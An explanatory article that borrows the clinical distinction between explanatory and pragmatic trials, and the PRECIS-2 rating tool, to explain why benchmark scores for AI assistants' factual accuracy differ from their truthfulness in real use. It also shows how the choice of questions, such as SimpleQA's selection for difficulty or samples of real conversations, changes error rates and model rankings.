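# Why benchmark scores do not predict how truthful AI assistants are in use, and how to design tests that do

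## Explanatory and pragmatic trials, and how the distinction applies to testing AI models

An AI assistant is a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It consists of a language model and its instructions, tools (such as web search), settings and interface. Assistants get some facts wrong, and developers and researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure how often. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models on the same material. Benchmarks for truthfulness usually use questions with known answers, and a person or another model decides whether each reply is right. Many scoring rules also account for abstention, where the model says it does not know or declines to give a specific answer.

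People who look up a benchmark score usually want to know an assistant's deployed truthfulness, which is how often its factual statements are right and how often it admits uncertainty in ordinary use. This can differ from the score for many reasons. Users ask different questions from those in the test, the product may search the web when the tested model could not, and no one in the test reads an answer and acts on it.

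A drug can do well in a closely supervised trial and achieve little at a local clinic. Doctors and statisticians have worked on this gap since the 1960s. They distinguish explanatory trials, run under controlled conditions to learn whether and why a treatment can work, from pragmatic trials, run under ordinary conditions to help someone choose between real options. The distinction and a rating tool that medical researchers later built on it both apply fairly well to AI evaluation, though the analogy fails in a few important ways.

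### The radiotherapy example

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients to treatments by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what they receive. After the UK Medical Research Council's streptomycin trial of 1948, it seemed self-evident that the purpose of such a trial was to get an unbiased estimate of what a treatment does. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (Zwarenstein, 2016) describes how this single purpose became two. In 1966 Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, distinguished trials of a drug's promise from trials meant to settle how to treat the next patient. A year earlier, the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch had distinguished a research attitude from a pragmatic one in *Attitude de recherche ou attitude pragmatique dans la formulation d'un problème* (1965), and their English article of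 1967 introduced the names "explanatory" and "pragmatic". They complained that most investigators had never decided which of two quite different problems their trial was meant to solve.

The 1967 article opens with a hypothetical cancer trial. A drug may make a tumour more sensitive to radiation, but patients must take it for 30 days before radiotherapy begins. The investigators want to compare the drug followed by radiotherapy with radiotherapy alone, and they must decide when the control group should start radiotherapy.

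If the control patients wait until day 31 to start radiotherapy, as the drug group does, the drug is the only difference between the groups. A better result in the drug group then means that the drug strengthens the radiotherapy. If the control patients start at once, as they would in any real hospital, they get radiotherapy a month earlier than the drug group, so the groups differ in both drug and timing. The result then shows which treatment a doctor should choose, but not why it works better.

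Suppose the drug raises survival by *a* = 5 percentage points, a month's delay lowers it by *d* = 8, and the two effects add. The explanatory trial, in which the control group waits, estimates *a*, a gain of 5 points, while the pragmatic trial, in which the control group is treated immediately, estimates *a* − *d*, a loss of 3. Both results are correct, but a doctor who knew only the explanatory one would send patients to the worse treatment. Enrolling more patients would not help, because a larger trial only estimates the same quantity more precisely. A trial with three groups would estimate both quantities, but it would mean asking some people with cancer to wait a month for no benefit to themselves.

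Like trials that use a waiting group, tests of language models routinely remove one factor to isolate another. For example, a developer may switch off web search to see what a model has retained from its training. The resulting score is a good measure of that, but someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant that searches the web needs to know how it performs with search on.

Schwartz and Lellouch applied the distinction to the rest of the trial's design. In an explanatory trial, investigators define the treatment strictly and choose patients who suit it. In a pragmatic trial, they start with the patients to whom the conclusions will apply and let the treatments vary as they would in practice. Explanatory trials often use a placebo to remove any effect of the patient's belief, while pragmatic trials include that effect as part of the treatment.

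Zwarenstein illustrates the contrast with two 1986 trials of the same dose of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart attack patients. ISAM enrolled about 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals, gave the control group a placebo, excluded people over 75 and took only those who could start treatment within six hours of their first symptoms. Its investigators found no statistically significant difference in deaths after 21 days, and their report focused on an enzyme that marks damage to the heart muscle. GISSI enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, over 90 percent of such units in Italy. Anyone who arrived within twelve hours and had no medical reason to avoid the drug could enter, and the control group got whatever care the hospital normally gave. After 21 days, 10.7 percent of the streptokinase patients had died, against 13 percent of the controls. GISSI was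 about seven times as large as ISAM, and its size alone could explain its clearer result. But its investigators could enroll that many patients because they excluded few people and collected little data.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical writers often name the same contrast by what each trial measures. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, takes the definitions from the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances. Effectiveness is the same balance under the usual circumstances of care. (Cochrane had a third term, efficiency, for the effect in relation to the resources it takes.)

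A treatment's effectiveness can fall short of its efficacy for reasons unrelated to the treatment itself. Haynes lists the accuracy of diagnosis, whether doctors prescribe the treatment properly, whether patients take it, and whether the health service offers it at all. Patients typically take less than half of what doctors prescribe. Suppose a treatment works in everyone who receives it correctly, and each of the four conditions holds for 80 percent of patients, independently of the others. The treatment then works in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of them, or about 41 percent. How well an AI assistant informs people also depends on several steps, from wording the question to reading the reply.

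Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) point out in *Making trials matter* that randomisation protects the comparison inside a trial but does not by itself make the result apply elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, illustrates the point with a diet trial. The researchers confined 19 adults with obesity to a hospital ward, fed them two diets with equal calories for six days each, had them walk on a treadmill for an hour a day, and took measurements such as the ratio of gases in their breath. This was a sound way to study metabolism, but it yields hardly any advice for people who choose their own food at home.

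Haynes also defends testing efficacy before effectiveness. A treatment that fails under ideal conditions will surely fail under ordinary ones, so a cheap controlled trial can rule it out early. Tests of truthfulness differ because their conditions, though controlled, are often far from ideal. Benchmark designers take tools away from the model and pick questions that models tend to get wrong, so a model with a poor score may be part of an assistant that looks things up and is right most of the time. The opposite also happens, and a model that scores well on tidy questions can do poorly on untidy ones. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper from 2026, reports both patterns in medicine, where many systems with strong accuracy on past data failed in practice and others with modest benchmark results brought real clinical benefit. A benchmark score therefore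 sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how truthful an assistant will be in use, and a reader cannot correct the score by subtracting a standard amount.

### PRECIS-2 and its counterpart for AI models

Few trials are purely explanatory or purely pragmatic. Schwartz and Lellouch acknowledged this in 1967, and later methodologists turned their two categories into a continuum with several dimensions. The standard tool for placing a trial on this continuum is PRECIS-2 (Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary). Investigators rate nine features of their trial's design, called domains, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). They plot the ratings on a wheel with nine spokes, with 1 nearest the hub, so a more pragmatic trial covers more of the wheel.

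*Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) stresses two rules for reading the wheel. The first is that no score is better in itself, and a 1 is a fault only if what the investigators wanted to know calls for a 5. The second is that "usual care", the standard of comparison in nearly all the domains, means care in the places where people will use the results, rather than care everywhere. For AI, the second rule means that nobody can say how pragmatic a test is until they have named a product and a group of users, because lawyers checking citations ordinarily use AI very differently from teenagers doing homework.

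Norton and colleagues have already adapted the tool for trials in which the participants are doctors and nurses and the "treatment" is, for example, a training course. They kept nine domains but changed the name, question or description of each. Three people then independently used the new version to score four trial protocols. The two domains that had changed most caused the most disagreement.

Adapting the domains to AI models first requires deciding how to assign the patient's roles. In medicine, the patient has the illness, takes the treatment and lives with the outcome. In a test of an assistant, the question stands in for the illness, the model with its tools delivers the treatment, and the person who asked, if there is one, lives with the outcome. The table below applies this mapping to the domains. Its last column scores a generic closed-book test, in which a model answers only from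 what it retained in training. The scores are illustrative judgements, not published ratings.

| Domain | Question about a clinical trial | Counterpart in a test of an assistant | Closed-book test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are the patients to those who would get the treatment in usual care? | How similar are the questions, and the people who ask them, to those the assistant meets in use? | 1 |
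| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding patients? | Do the questions come out of ordinary use, or did someone write or hunt for them? | 1 |
| Setting | How different is the place from the usual place of care? | Does the test run in the product people use, or on the bare model? | 1 |
| Organisation | How different are the resources and the expertise of the staff? | How do the tools, instructions and computing time differ from the product's? | 1 |
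| Flexibility of delivery | How tightly does a protocol govern the way staff give the treatment? | How tightly do the testers fix the wording, the format and the number of turns? | 1 |
| Flexibility of adherence | How hard do staff press patients to keep to the treatment? | Are people free to misread, ignore, check or query an answer? | blank |
| Follow-up | How much more closely do investigators watch patients than usual? | How closely, and for how long, do testers watch what becomes of an answer? | 2 |
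| Primary outcome | How directly does the main outcome matter to patients? | How directly does the scored result matter to the person asking? | 3 |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data enters the analysis? | Does the score count every question, including abstentions and failed runs? | 5 |

Imagine a test of a few thousand questions, each with one short, undisputed answer, such as the year of a minor treaty or the birthplace of a chemist. A script sends the questions to the model one at a time through an API, with web search switched off. A grader compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly. Now suppose someone wants to use this score to judge a general-purpose consumer assistant that can search the web.

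Eligibility gets a 1 because the designers admitted only questions with a single short answer, and often only those that earlier models had missed. A medical trial with many exclusions would also get a 1 on PRECIS-2. A pragmatic test would instead sample from the assistant's operational profile, the probability distribution of the requests and conditions it encounters in use. Recruitment gets a 1 because the questions were written for the test by people who did not have the problems that lead real users to ask questions.

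The scores for setting and organisation both depend on the product. The test runs the model without search and outside any product, under conditions that the consumer never sees. PRECIS-2 describes the explanatory end of the organisation domain as extra staff, training and money, whereas a closed-book test takes resources away. Organisation still scores 1 because the score reflects distance from ordinary use. The same test would score perhaps 4 on organisation if the product were an assistant that runs on a phone without a connection. For delivery, the fixed wording and single turn correspond to a strict protocol.

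The adherence domain of PRECIS-2 is awkward to score for AI tests. Under the instructions set out in *Framing the conversation* (Lipman, Loudon and colleagues, 2017), raters leave it blank where compliance cannot arise, as when a surgeon operates on a patient who has already consented. A closed-book test has no user, so leaving adherence blank seems right as long as the claim is about the assistant's statements. If the claim is about what people come to believe, adherence should be scored 1, because inferring people's beliefs from the benchmark score assumes perfect compliance: every user reads every answer correctly and accepts it. Randomised user studies test that assumption.

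The 2 for follow-up is a compromise, and a different score could be reasonable. Graders check every answer, far more than anyone does in daily life, which points to a 1. In medicine, though, intensive follow-up is explanatory largely because extra visits change how patients behave, and a grader who reads an answer afterwards cannot change it. However, the grader looks no further than that answer, so a mistake that the user would have caught two messages later counts in full.

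The closed-book test's primary outcome is more pragmatic than its reputation suggests. Medical trials at the explanatory end often rely on a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. *Understanding controlled trials*, an explainer in the BMJ, contrasts a fall in blood pressure with a reduction in strokes. The closed-book test measures whether a stated fact is true, which matters directly to the person who asked. But PRECIS-2 also treats central adjudication and expertise unavailable in usual care as explanatory, and the test's grader has an answer key that no user has. The grader also checks one short fact, while a real reply may contain a dozen. Benchmarks rarely measure later outcomes, such as whether the user made a better decision. An earlier count classified 789 of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models as nominally about planning or recommending treatment.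 *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) re-examined those 789 and found that only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks that used real patient outcomes as their standard of truth.

The test scores 5 for primary analysis because its headline figure covers every question. In a trial of the drug anturane after heart attacks, investigators left some patients out of the results they submitted to the US drug regulator. When a statistician put those patients back, the result was no longer statistically significant. Regulators have since required analysis by intention to treat, which keeps every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned. A tester who reports accuracy only on the questions a model chose to answer is doing something close to what the anturane investigators did, and the score for this domain would drop to 1 or 2. Accuracy on answered questions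 is still useful, but it describes a set of questions that the model selected.

Such scores are informative, but a difference of one point should carry little weight. Lipman and colleagues had the lead investigators of five pragmatic trials rate their own designs twice, about a year apart. Of the 45 pairs of ratings, 24 changed, but the design itself had changed in only three of those cases. Darker, Loudon and colleagues (2022), in *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*, had seven team members rate one Irish trial of a programme to help women stop smoking. Their scores were within a point of each other on most domains but ranged from 1 to 4 on recruitment. The exercise was still useful, because the team had meant the trial to be pragmatic but rated it more explanatory than pragmatic. Kirsty Loudon, who led the development of PRECIS-2, is an author of both studies and of the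 adaptation by Norton and colleagues, so most of this evidence comes from people closely involved with the tool.

*The importance of decision intent* argues that it is a mistake to label a finished trial pragmatic or explanatory by its scores alone, because the label should also depend on the decision the investigators meant to inform. The same applies to benchmarks. A row of 1s is not a flaw in a closed-book test designed to measure what a model retains, but it is misleading for a company, a buyer or a journalist to quote the test's result as the error rate of a product.

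### Earlier uses in AI evaluation

Earlier work has applied parts of this vocabulary to AI. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) draws on medicine and education to call for evaluations of effectiveness, meaning the extent to which someone can establish a causal link between using a tool and a desired result in a given context. The study covers the checklists, documentation templates and fairness-testing software that developers use, not the models. Its review of 37 publications on 27 such tools found mostly small usability studies, and little on whether the tools changed how anyone built AI. *Real-Life Testing*, an undated blog post, applies the explanatory–pragmatic contrast and PRECIS-2 directly to machine learning. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws instead on the strict sequence of clinical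 trial stages that a drug passes through before it reaches vulnerable patients.

The most developed proposal comes from health care. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write the gap between performance in deployment, *R*<sub>D</sub>, and performance on the benchmark, *R*<sub>B</sub>, as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption *a* that fails in practice:

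*R*<sub>D</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub> = Σ Γ<sub>a</sub>

Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions by the data needed to check them. Task assumptions concern the conversations, such as whether patients word their questions as doctors do, and a tester can check them against samples of real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the user or the model makes the final decision, and only experiments with people can settle them. When they applied the scheme to one medical trial, they attributed 31 of the 61 percentage points between benchmark and use to task assumptions and the other 30 to outcome assumptions.

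Of the nine domains, eligibility, recruitment and delivery fall mostly on the task side, and adherence and the primary outcome fall mostly on the outcome side. If the split holds, even a better benchmark could close only the task part of the gap. The even division is less reliable than the idea that the gap has these two parts. The 30 points are a remainder, so they include anything the analysis left out. Raman and colleagues also warn that the size of each contribution depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, and that the figures may not apply to other cases.

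### Where the analogy fails

A clinical trial estimates the difference a treatment makes, whereas a benchmark usually reports only how well a model scored. In GISSI, 2.3 fewer patients per hundred died with the treatment than with the care they would otherwise have had. "The model answered 62 percent of the questions correctly" includes no such comparison. An assistant that is right 90 percent of the time makes people better informed if they would otherwise have used a source that is right 80 percent of the time, but worse informed if it replaces one that is right 97 percent of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise distinguishes benchmark testing, which compares a model's outputs with a fixed test set, from trials, in which investigators assign people to have access to AI or not and measure what changes.

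Even a very high test score does not show how much a model helps the people who use it. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, nobody could tell from this result whether access to such a model would enable a novice to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them, and researchers had to run a randomised trial to find out.

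Practitioners seem to have adjusted to this by reading benchmark scores as signs of relative difference between models. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy and Reuel, 2024) reports this from interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. The reading is sensible because a difference between two models' scores on the same questions measures the effect of swapping one model for the other. If the questions are unusually hard, both scores will be too low to describe ordinary use, though the gap between them may stay about the same. But the gap can disappear when conditions change. Suppose one model beats another by 45 percent to 40 percent with search switched off, and both reach 92 percent with search on. The first comparison is correct, but it doesn't help a buyer who will use the model with search on.

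A buyer also needs less certainty than a scientist. Schwartz and Lellouch observed in 1967 that when two treatments are equally good, recommending either does no harm, so a pragmatic trial should guard against recommending the worse treatment as the better one. Zwarenstein notes that designing for that error alone would cut the required number of patients by more than half, but that trialists never adopted the idea. The same reasoning fits the choice between two AI assistants, because if both are equally truthful, a user who is wrongly told that one is ahead loses no truthfulness by choosing it.

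AI models are easier to test than medical treatments in one respect, because the same model can be tested repeatedly under different conditions. A patient can't receive both immediate and delayed radiotherapy, but a tester can put the same question to the same model a hundred times, with search and without, in the product and outside it. *Model Medicine* (2026) emphasises that investigators can copy the "patient", treat one copy, leave the other alone and compare the two with every other condition held equal, provided their measuring instruments are valid. Testers can therefore mostly avoid the dilemma of the 30-day wait by running both the explanatory and the pragmatic comparison and measuring the difference. This applies to the parts of the design that concern the model, chiefly setting, organisation and delivery. An experiment on what users conclude still needs separate groups, random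 assignment and more time, as in medicine, because a user who has read one answer can't then be tested as if they hadn't.

Long trials are difficult to run on AI assistants because the assistant can change before the trial ends. Streptokinase was the same drug at the end of the GISSI trial as at the start, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant, rewrite its hidden instructions or change its search tool within weeks, often without telling users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many existing trial standards assume an intervention that does not change, and recommends that investigators pin the model version for the length of a study. Pinning prevents a model change partway through the study from distorting the comparison, but it also makes the trial more explanatory, because the public meanwhile moves on to the new version.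 GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that long, rigorous studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It suggests an ongoing series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmarks still track what happens to people.

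## Which questions are tested: difficult sets and samples of real use

After choosing a model version, a tester must choose the questions. The closed-book test scored 1 on eligibility and recruitment, the two PRECIS-2 domains that concern this choice. Changing only the questions can make a model's error rate several times higher, and can also reverse the ranking of two models.

### The operational profile

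Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A fault in a program causes a failure only when an input triggers it, so two people running the same program can see very different failure rates. Engineers therefore measure reliability against an operational profile, the distribution of requests and conditions in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks from its operational profile without a failure.

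For an assistant, the conditions include the language and the conversation so far. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the next request is *x*, and *f*(*x*) for the probability that the assistant fails on *x*, for instance by stating something false. The failure rate in use is the sum, over all possible requests, of the two multiplied together:

*F* = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the sum for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, so *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. Here *f*(*x*) is a probability, because a language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

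A benchmark's error rate is the same kind of sum, but each of the benchmark's *n* questions has a weight of 1/*n* and every other request has a weight of zero. There is no reason to expect the error rate to equal *F* unless the testers sampled their questions from *p* or can correct for how they chose them.

The weights given to different kinds of questions can affect the average score more than the choice of model does. In experiments by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. If nine in ten of a user's requests resemble the first set, the weighted average is about 87 percent. If nine in ten resemble the second, it is about 59 percent. Both mixes are invented, and Zhao notes that the profiles in the original experiments were also illustrative. Measured profiles are scarce, although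 Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on how groups of users use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data of this kind.

A model also has a separate profile for each group of users. The company that sells it may care about the failure rate across all requests, a programmer about the rate on coding requests, and a Python developer about the rate on requests for Python code.

### Finding faults and accepting a system

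Zhao distinguishes two reasons for testing. Developers use debug testing to find failures and remove their causes, so it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether it fails rarely enough for a stated purpose. Zhao compares this to learning to drive. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, so the number of stalls in a lesson on hill starts would be a poor way to predict how often the learner will stall on the way to work.

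The classic evidence that the two purposes differ is Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each surfaced, on average, roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao's arithmetic shows how little such faults matter to users. Removing a hundred of them lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team that measured its progress by the number of faults it had fixed would wrongly rate the first change as the bigger improvement.

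A thousand questions that a model answers wrongly are a list of faults in the same sense. The list is useful to developers and can show that a new version has fixed old mistakes, but it contains no information about how often people ask those questions. For this reason, Zhao places benchmarks of curated, difficult tasks closer to debug testing. Zhao accepts that a benchmark can support an acceptance decision if its makers justify the link between its questions and some actual use.

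Zhao gives an example of an acceptance claim, which is quite different from a leaderboard score. A company will accept a version of its customer-support assistant for billing disputes only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for serious failures is below 2.5 percent of conversations. If no serious failures occurred, testers would need 119 independent conversations sampled from the expected use, since 0.975<sup>119</sup> is just under 0.05. That test would be good evidence for the decision to accept the version, even if it gave the developers nothing to fix.

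### How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, model A gives wrong answers to 20 percent of obscure questions and 4 percent of everyday ones. Model B gives wrong answers to 40 percent of obscure questions and 2 percent of everyday ones. Obscure questions make up 80 percent of the benchmark, because everyday ones no longer separate good models from each other. Only 5 percent of the questions users will ask the assistant are obscure.

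| Share of obscure questions | Model A: wrong answers, of all questions | Model B: wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the benchmark) | 16.8% | 32.4% |
| 9.1% (break-even) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5% (actual use) | 4.8% | 3.9% |

A makes about half as many errors as B on the benchmark, but B is more truthful in use, and remains so as long as fewer than one question in eleven is obscure. A user who asks ten independent questions has a 67 percent chance of getting no wrong answers from B and a 61 percent chance with A. The benchmark's questions and grading are sound, and its comparison would be correct for archivists who mostly ask about obscure things.

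A tester who knows the profile can correct the result without asking new questions, by weighting each question by its category's share in use divided by its share in the test. The weight is 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 for obscure questions and 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for everyday ones. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions. Model A gets 160 obscure and 8 everyday questions wrong, so its weighted count is 160 × 0.0625 + 8 × 4.75 = 48, which gives an error rate in use of 4.8 percent. Model B gets 320 and 4 wrong, for a weighted count of 39 and a rate of 3.9 percent. Testers can also deliberately try failure-prone cases more often than users meet them, then weight the outcomes back to the frequencies in use, which statisticians call importance sampling. Zhao points out that this allows a single set of tests to serve both for finding faults and for accepting a system.

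The correction makes the estimates less precise, because nearly all of the weighted result now depends on the 200 everyday questions, on which A made eight errors and B made four. The standard error of A's corrected rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so B's lead of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. A random sample of about 260 questions from actual use would have estimated A's rate as precisely as these 1,000 do.

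Testers often know the profile only roughly. When exact frequencies can't be justified, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If the share of obscure questions is between 5 and 15 percent, A's error rate is between 4.8 and 6.4 percent and B's is between 3.9 and 7.7 percent. Either model could have the lower error rate within that range, so the tester should report that the evidence does not show which is better.

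Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of question that the test lacks, because there are no results to weight. Suppose that 30 percent of requests concern events of the past week, that the benchmark has no such questions, and that model B's error rate of 3.9 percent applies only to the other 70 percent. Then B's overall error rate could be anything from 2.7 percent, if it answers every question about recent events correctly, to 32.7 percent, if it gets them all wrong. Adding more questions of the kinds already tested would not narrow this range.

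The calculation also fails when the questions within a category differ in difficulty from the ones people ask. For example, if the designers kept only the "everyday" questions that some model had got wrong, the 4 percent and the 2 percent would both be too high, and correcting the proportions of the categories would not fix this.

### Questions selected because models got them wrong

Many designers select questions this way. SimpleQA, a widely used closed-book benchmark from OpenAI, has 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's AI trainers, who are employed to write and label data, made them. A trainer wrote a question with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, then read answers to it from four OpenAI models. The question could stay only if at least one answer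 was wrong. Otherwise, the trainer had to write another. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. A second trainer independently answered each remaining question, and the team dropped those on which the two trainers disagreed.

An invented example shows how much this filter can raise the error rate. Models always answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and answer each of the other 100 wrongly half the time, so the average error rate is 5 percent. The filter removes all 900 easy questions. It keeps a hard one unless all four answers are right, which has a probability of one in sixteen, so about 94 questions remain. A new attempt at those 94 has an error rate of 50 percent, ten times the rate for the original pool. Weighting the remaining questions can't recover the original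 rate, because the easy questions had no chance of entering the test and the published set doesn't show how many were removed.

Wei and colleagues worried about a narrower form of bias, that the questions might be hard only for OpenAI's own models. They tested Anthropic's Claude models, which also scored low, and concluded that the benchmark was probably hard for leading models in general. This result reasonably supports using SimpleQA to compare companies' models, but it does not show how hard the questions are compared with what people ask.

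The trainers' habits also shaped the set. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), whose *SimpleQA Verified* is Google's cleaned-up version of the set, found that most of SimpleQA asks for niche knowledge and that 119 of its questions are about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. About a third of all answers are dates. The Google team removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and balanced the topics, partly so that the questions would represent what users might ask about. But they had no usage data to guide the balancing, and some of their steps had nothing to do with users. For example, they removed 809 questions because the publishers of the supporting web pages restrict how AI companies crawl their sites.

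Haas and colleagues also made the selection for difficulty stricter. Where several questions relied on the same source page, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Cleaning had made the test easier, because models had lost points on faulty questions. As a last step, the team therefore dropped 73 questions that all the leading models got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then fell from 58.4 to 55.6, without any change to the model. Their stated aim was to leave developers room to improve. A benchmark that every model passes is useless for ranking, so designers keep removing questions that assistants answer reliably.

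### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI also tests new models on questions from real users. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, describes a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. The company removed identifying details, had the new models answer again, and counted how many responses contained any factual error and how many repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. OpenAI says the set is meant to capture cases especially prone to hallucination, "not a representative slice of all production traffic".

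These conversations are closer to ordinary use than SimpleQA is, because people asked the questions for their own reasons. But a conversation enters the set only if the model made an error and the user noticed and reported it. People notice errors most easily on subjects they already know, and someone who asks because they don't know the answer may accept a plausible mistake. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people who checked models' answers overlooked some errors, particularly on difficult questions. The set therefore probably underrepresents the errors that mislead people most.

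A model can also appear to improve on a flagged set without having changed. If it gets certain questions wrong half the time, a set of its reported errors includes only the times it got them wrong, and it will get about half of them right when it answers them again. Running the old and new models side by side, as OpenAI did, removes most of this problem. Some of it can remain, because the set over-represents the weak points of the models that produced the flags, which OpenAI identifies only as its "prior models". Users also could not have flagged mistakes that only the new model makes, because nobody outside the company had used it. The result is good evidence that OpenAI has fixed many known errors, which is the purpose of debug testing.

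### A sample of real conversations

To estimate a failure rate in use, a tester needs conversations that nobody selected for their errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a public attempt to build such a set. It contains 400 dialogues from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and language models recorded from April to August 2023. Each dialogue has two questions and two answers, and human annotators judged 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4 percent, to contain a hallucination.

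That figure describes 25 models from 2023 and should not be quoted as the error rate of any current assistant. It also counts more than factual errors as hallucinations. Of the 251 answers, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 failed to match the user's request, and 9 contradicted themselves or the earlier conversation. In one published example, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the reply described what it is. Counting only conflicts with facts, the rate is 157 out of 800, or just under 20 percent. The labels are also uncertain, because three annotators reached only moderate agreement on the first 200 dialogues (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one person labelled the rest alone.

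Ren and colleagues filtered their conversations heavily so that people could label them, though they did not select for difficulty. They kept English dialogues with exactly two exchanges and removed any with redacted names, unsafe content, or questions shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. This left about 48,000 of the original million. They grouped these into clusters by subject and dropped the clusters about writing stories or code, because such output is hard to mark right or wrong. From the remaining 25,600 or so, they sampled each cluster in proportion to its size, choosing the dialogues nearest its centre. The 31.4 percent is therefore a rate for typical examples of about 2.6 percent of the original conversations.

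Even a perfect sample of those conversations would represent only the people who had them. In another published example, a user posed a version of the well-known puzzle about the combined price of a bat and a ball, presumably to test the model. Such questions affect the overall hallucination rate because rates differ widely by subject. For mathematics and number problems, 60 percent of answers contained hallucinations, so the overall figure depends on how many visitors in 2023 set puzzles. A tester who knew the mix of subjects in a current product could in principle reweight the results, but with 400 dialogues in 24 clusters, about 17 in each on average, the rates for single subjects are too rough for that.

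### Two samples of doctors' questions

In 2026 two research teams tested AI systems on questions that doctors had asked at work, and came to opposite conclusions. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., Nature Medicine, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians. The first manuscript relied on public benchmarks, and a reviewer objected that the questions might have been in the models' training data. The reviewer also noted that OpenAI had created both HealthBench, one of the benchmarks, and the model that graded the answers, and that an OpenAI model was among the best performers.

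According to the published review file, the team responded by adding 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had put to a secure version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate, and all twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models higher.

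These averages combine correctness with completeness, safety and clarity. The physicians also marked answers that contained hallucinations, and the systems did not differ significantly on this measure. A test of 100 questions can detect only large differences in rare errors. If a system gave 3 false answers in 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Spichak (2026) reported in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that the makers of UpToDate objected to a "limited, non-reproducible sample". The researchers had released their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set.

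*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence itself in one week of June. A total of 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties, again without knowing the source. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored −21.1.

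In each study, the kind of system that the questions came from did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that the source of the questions may partly explain this, because doctors may take different questions to a specialised tool than to a general chatbot. People also tend to stop asking a product the things it answers badly, so testing on questions from a product's own records may favour it further over a rival.

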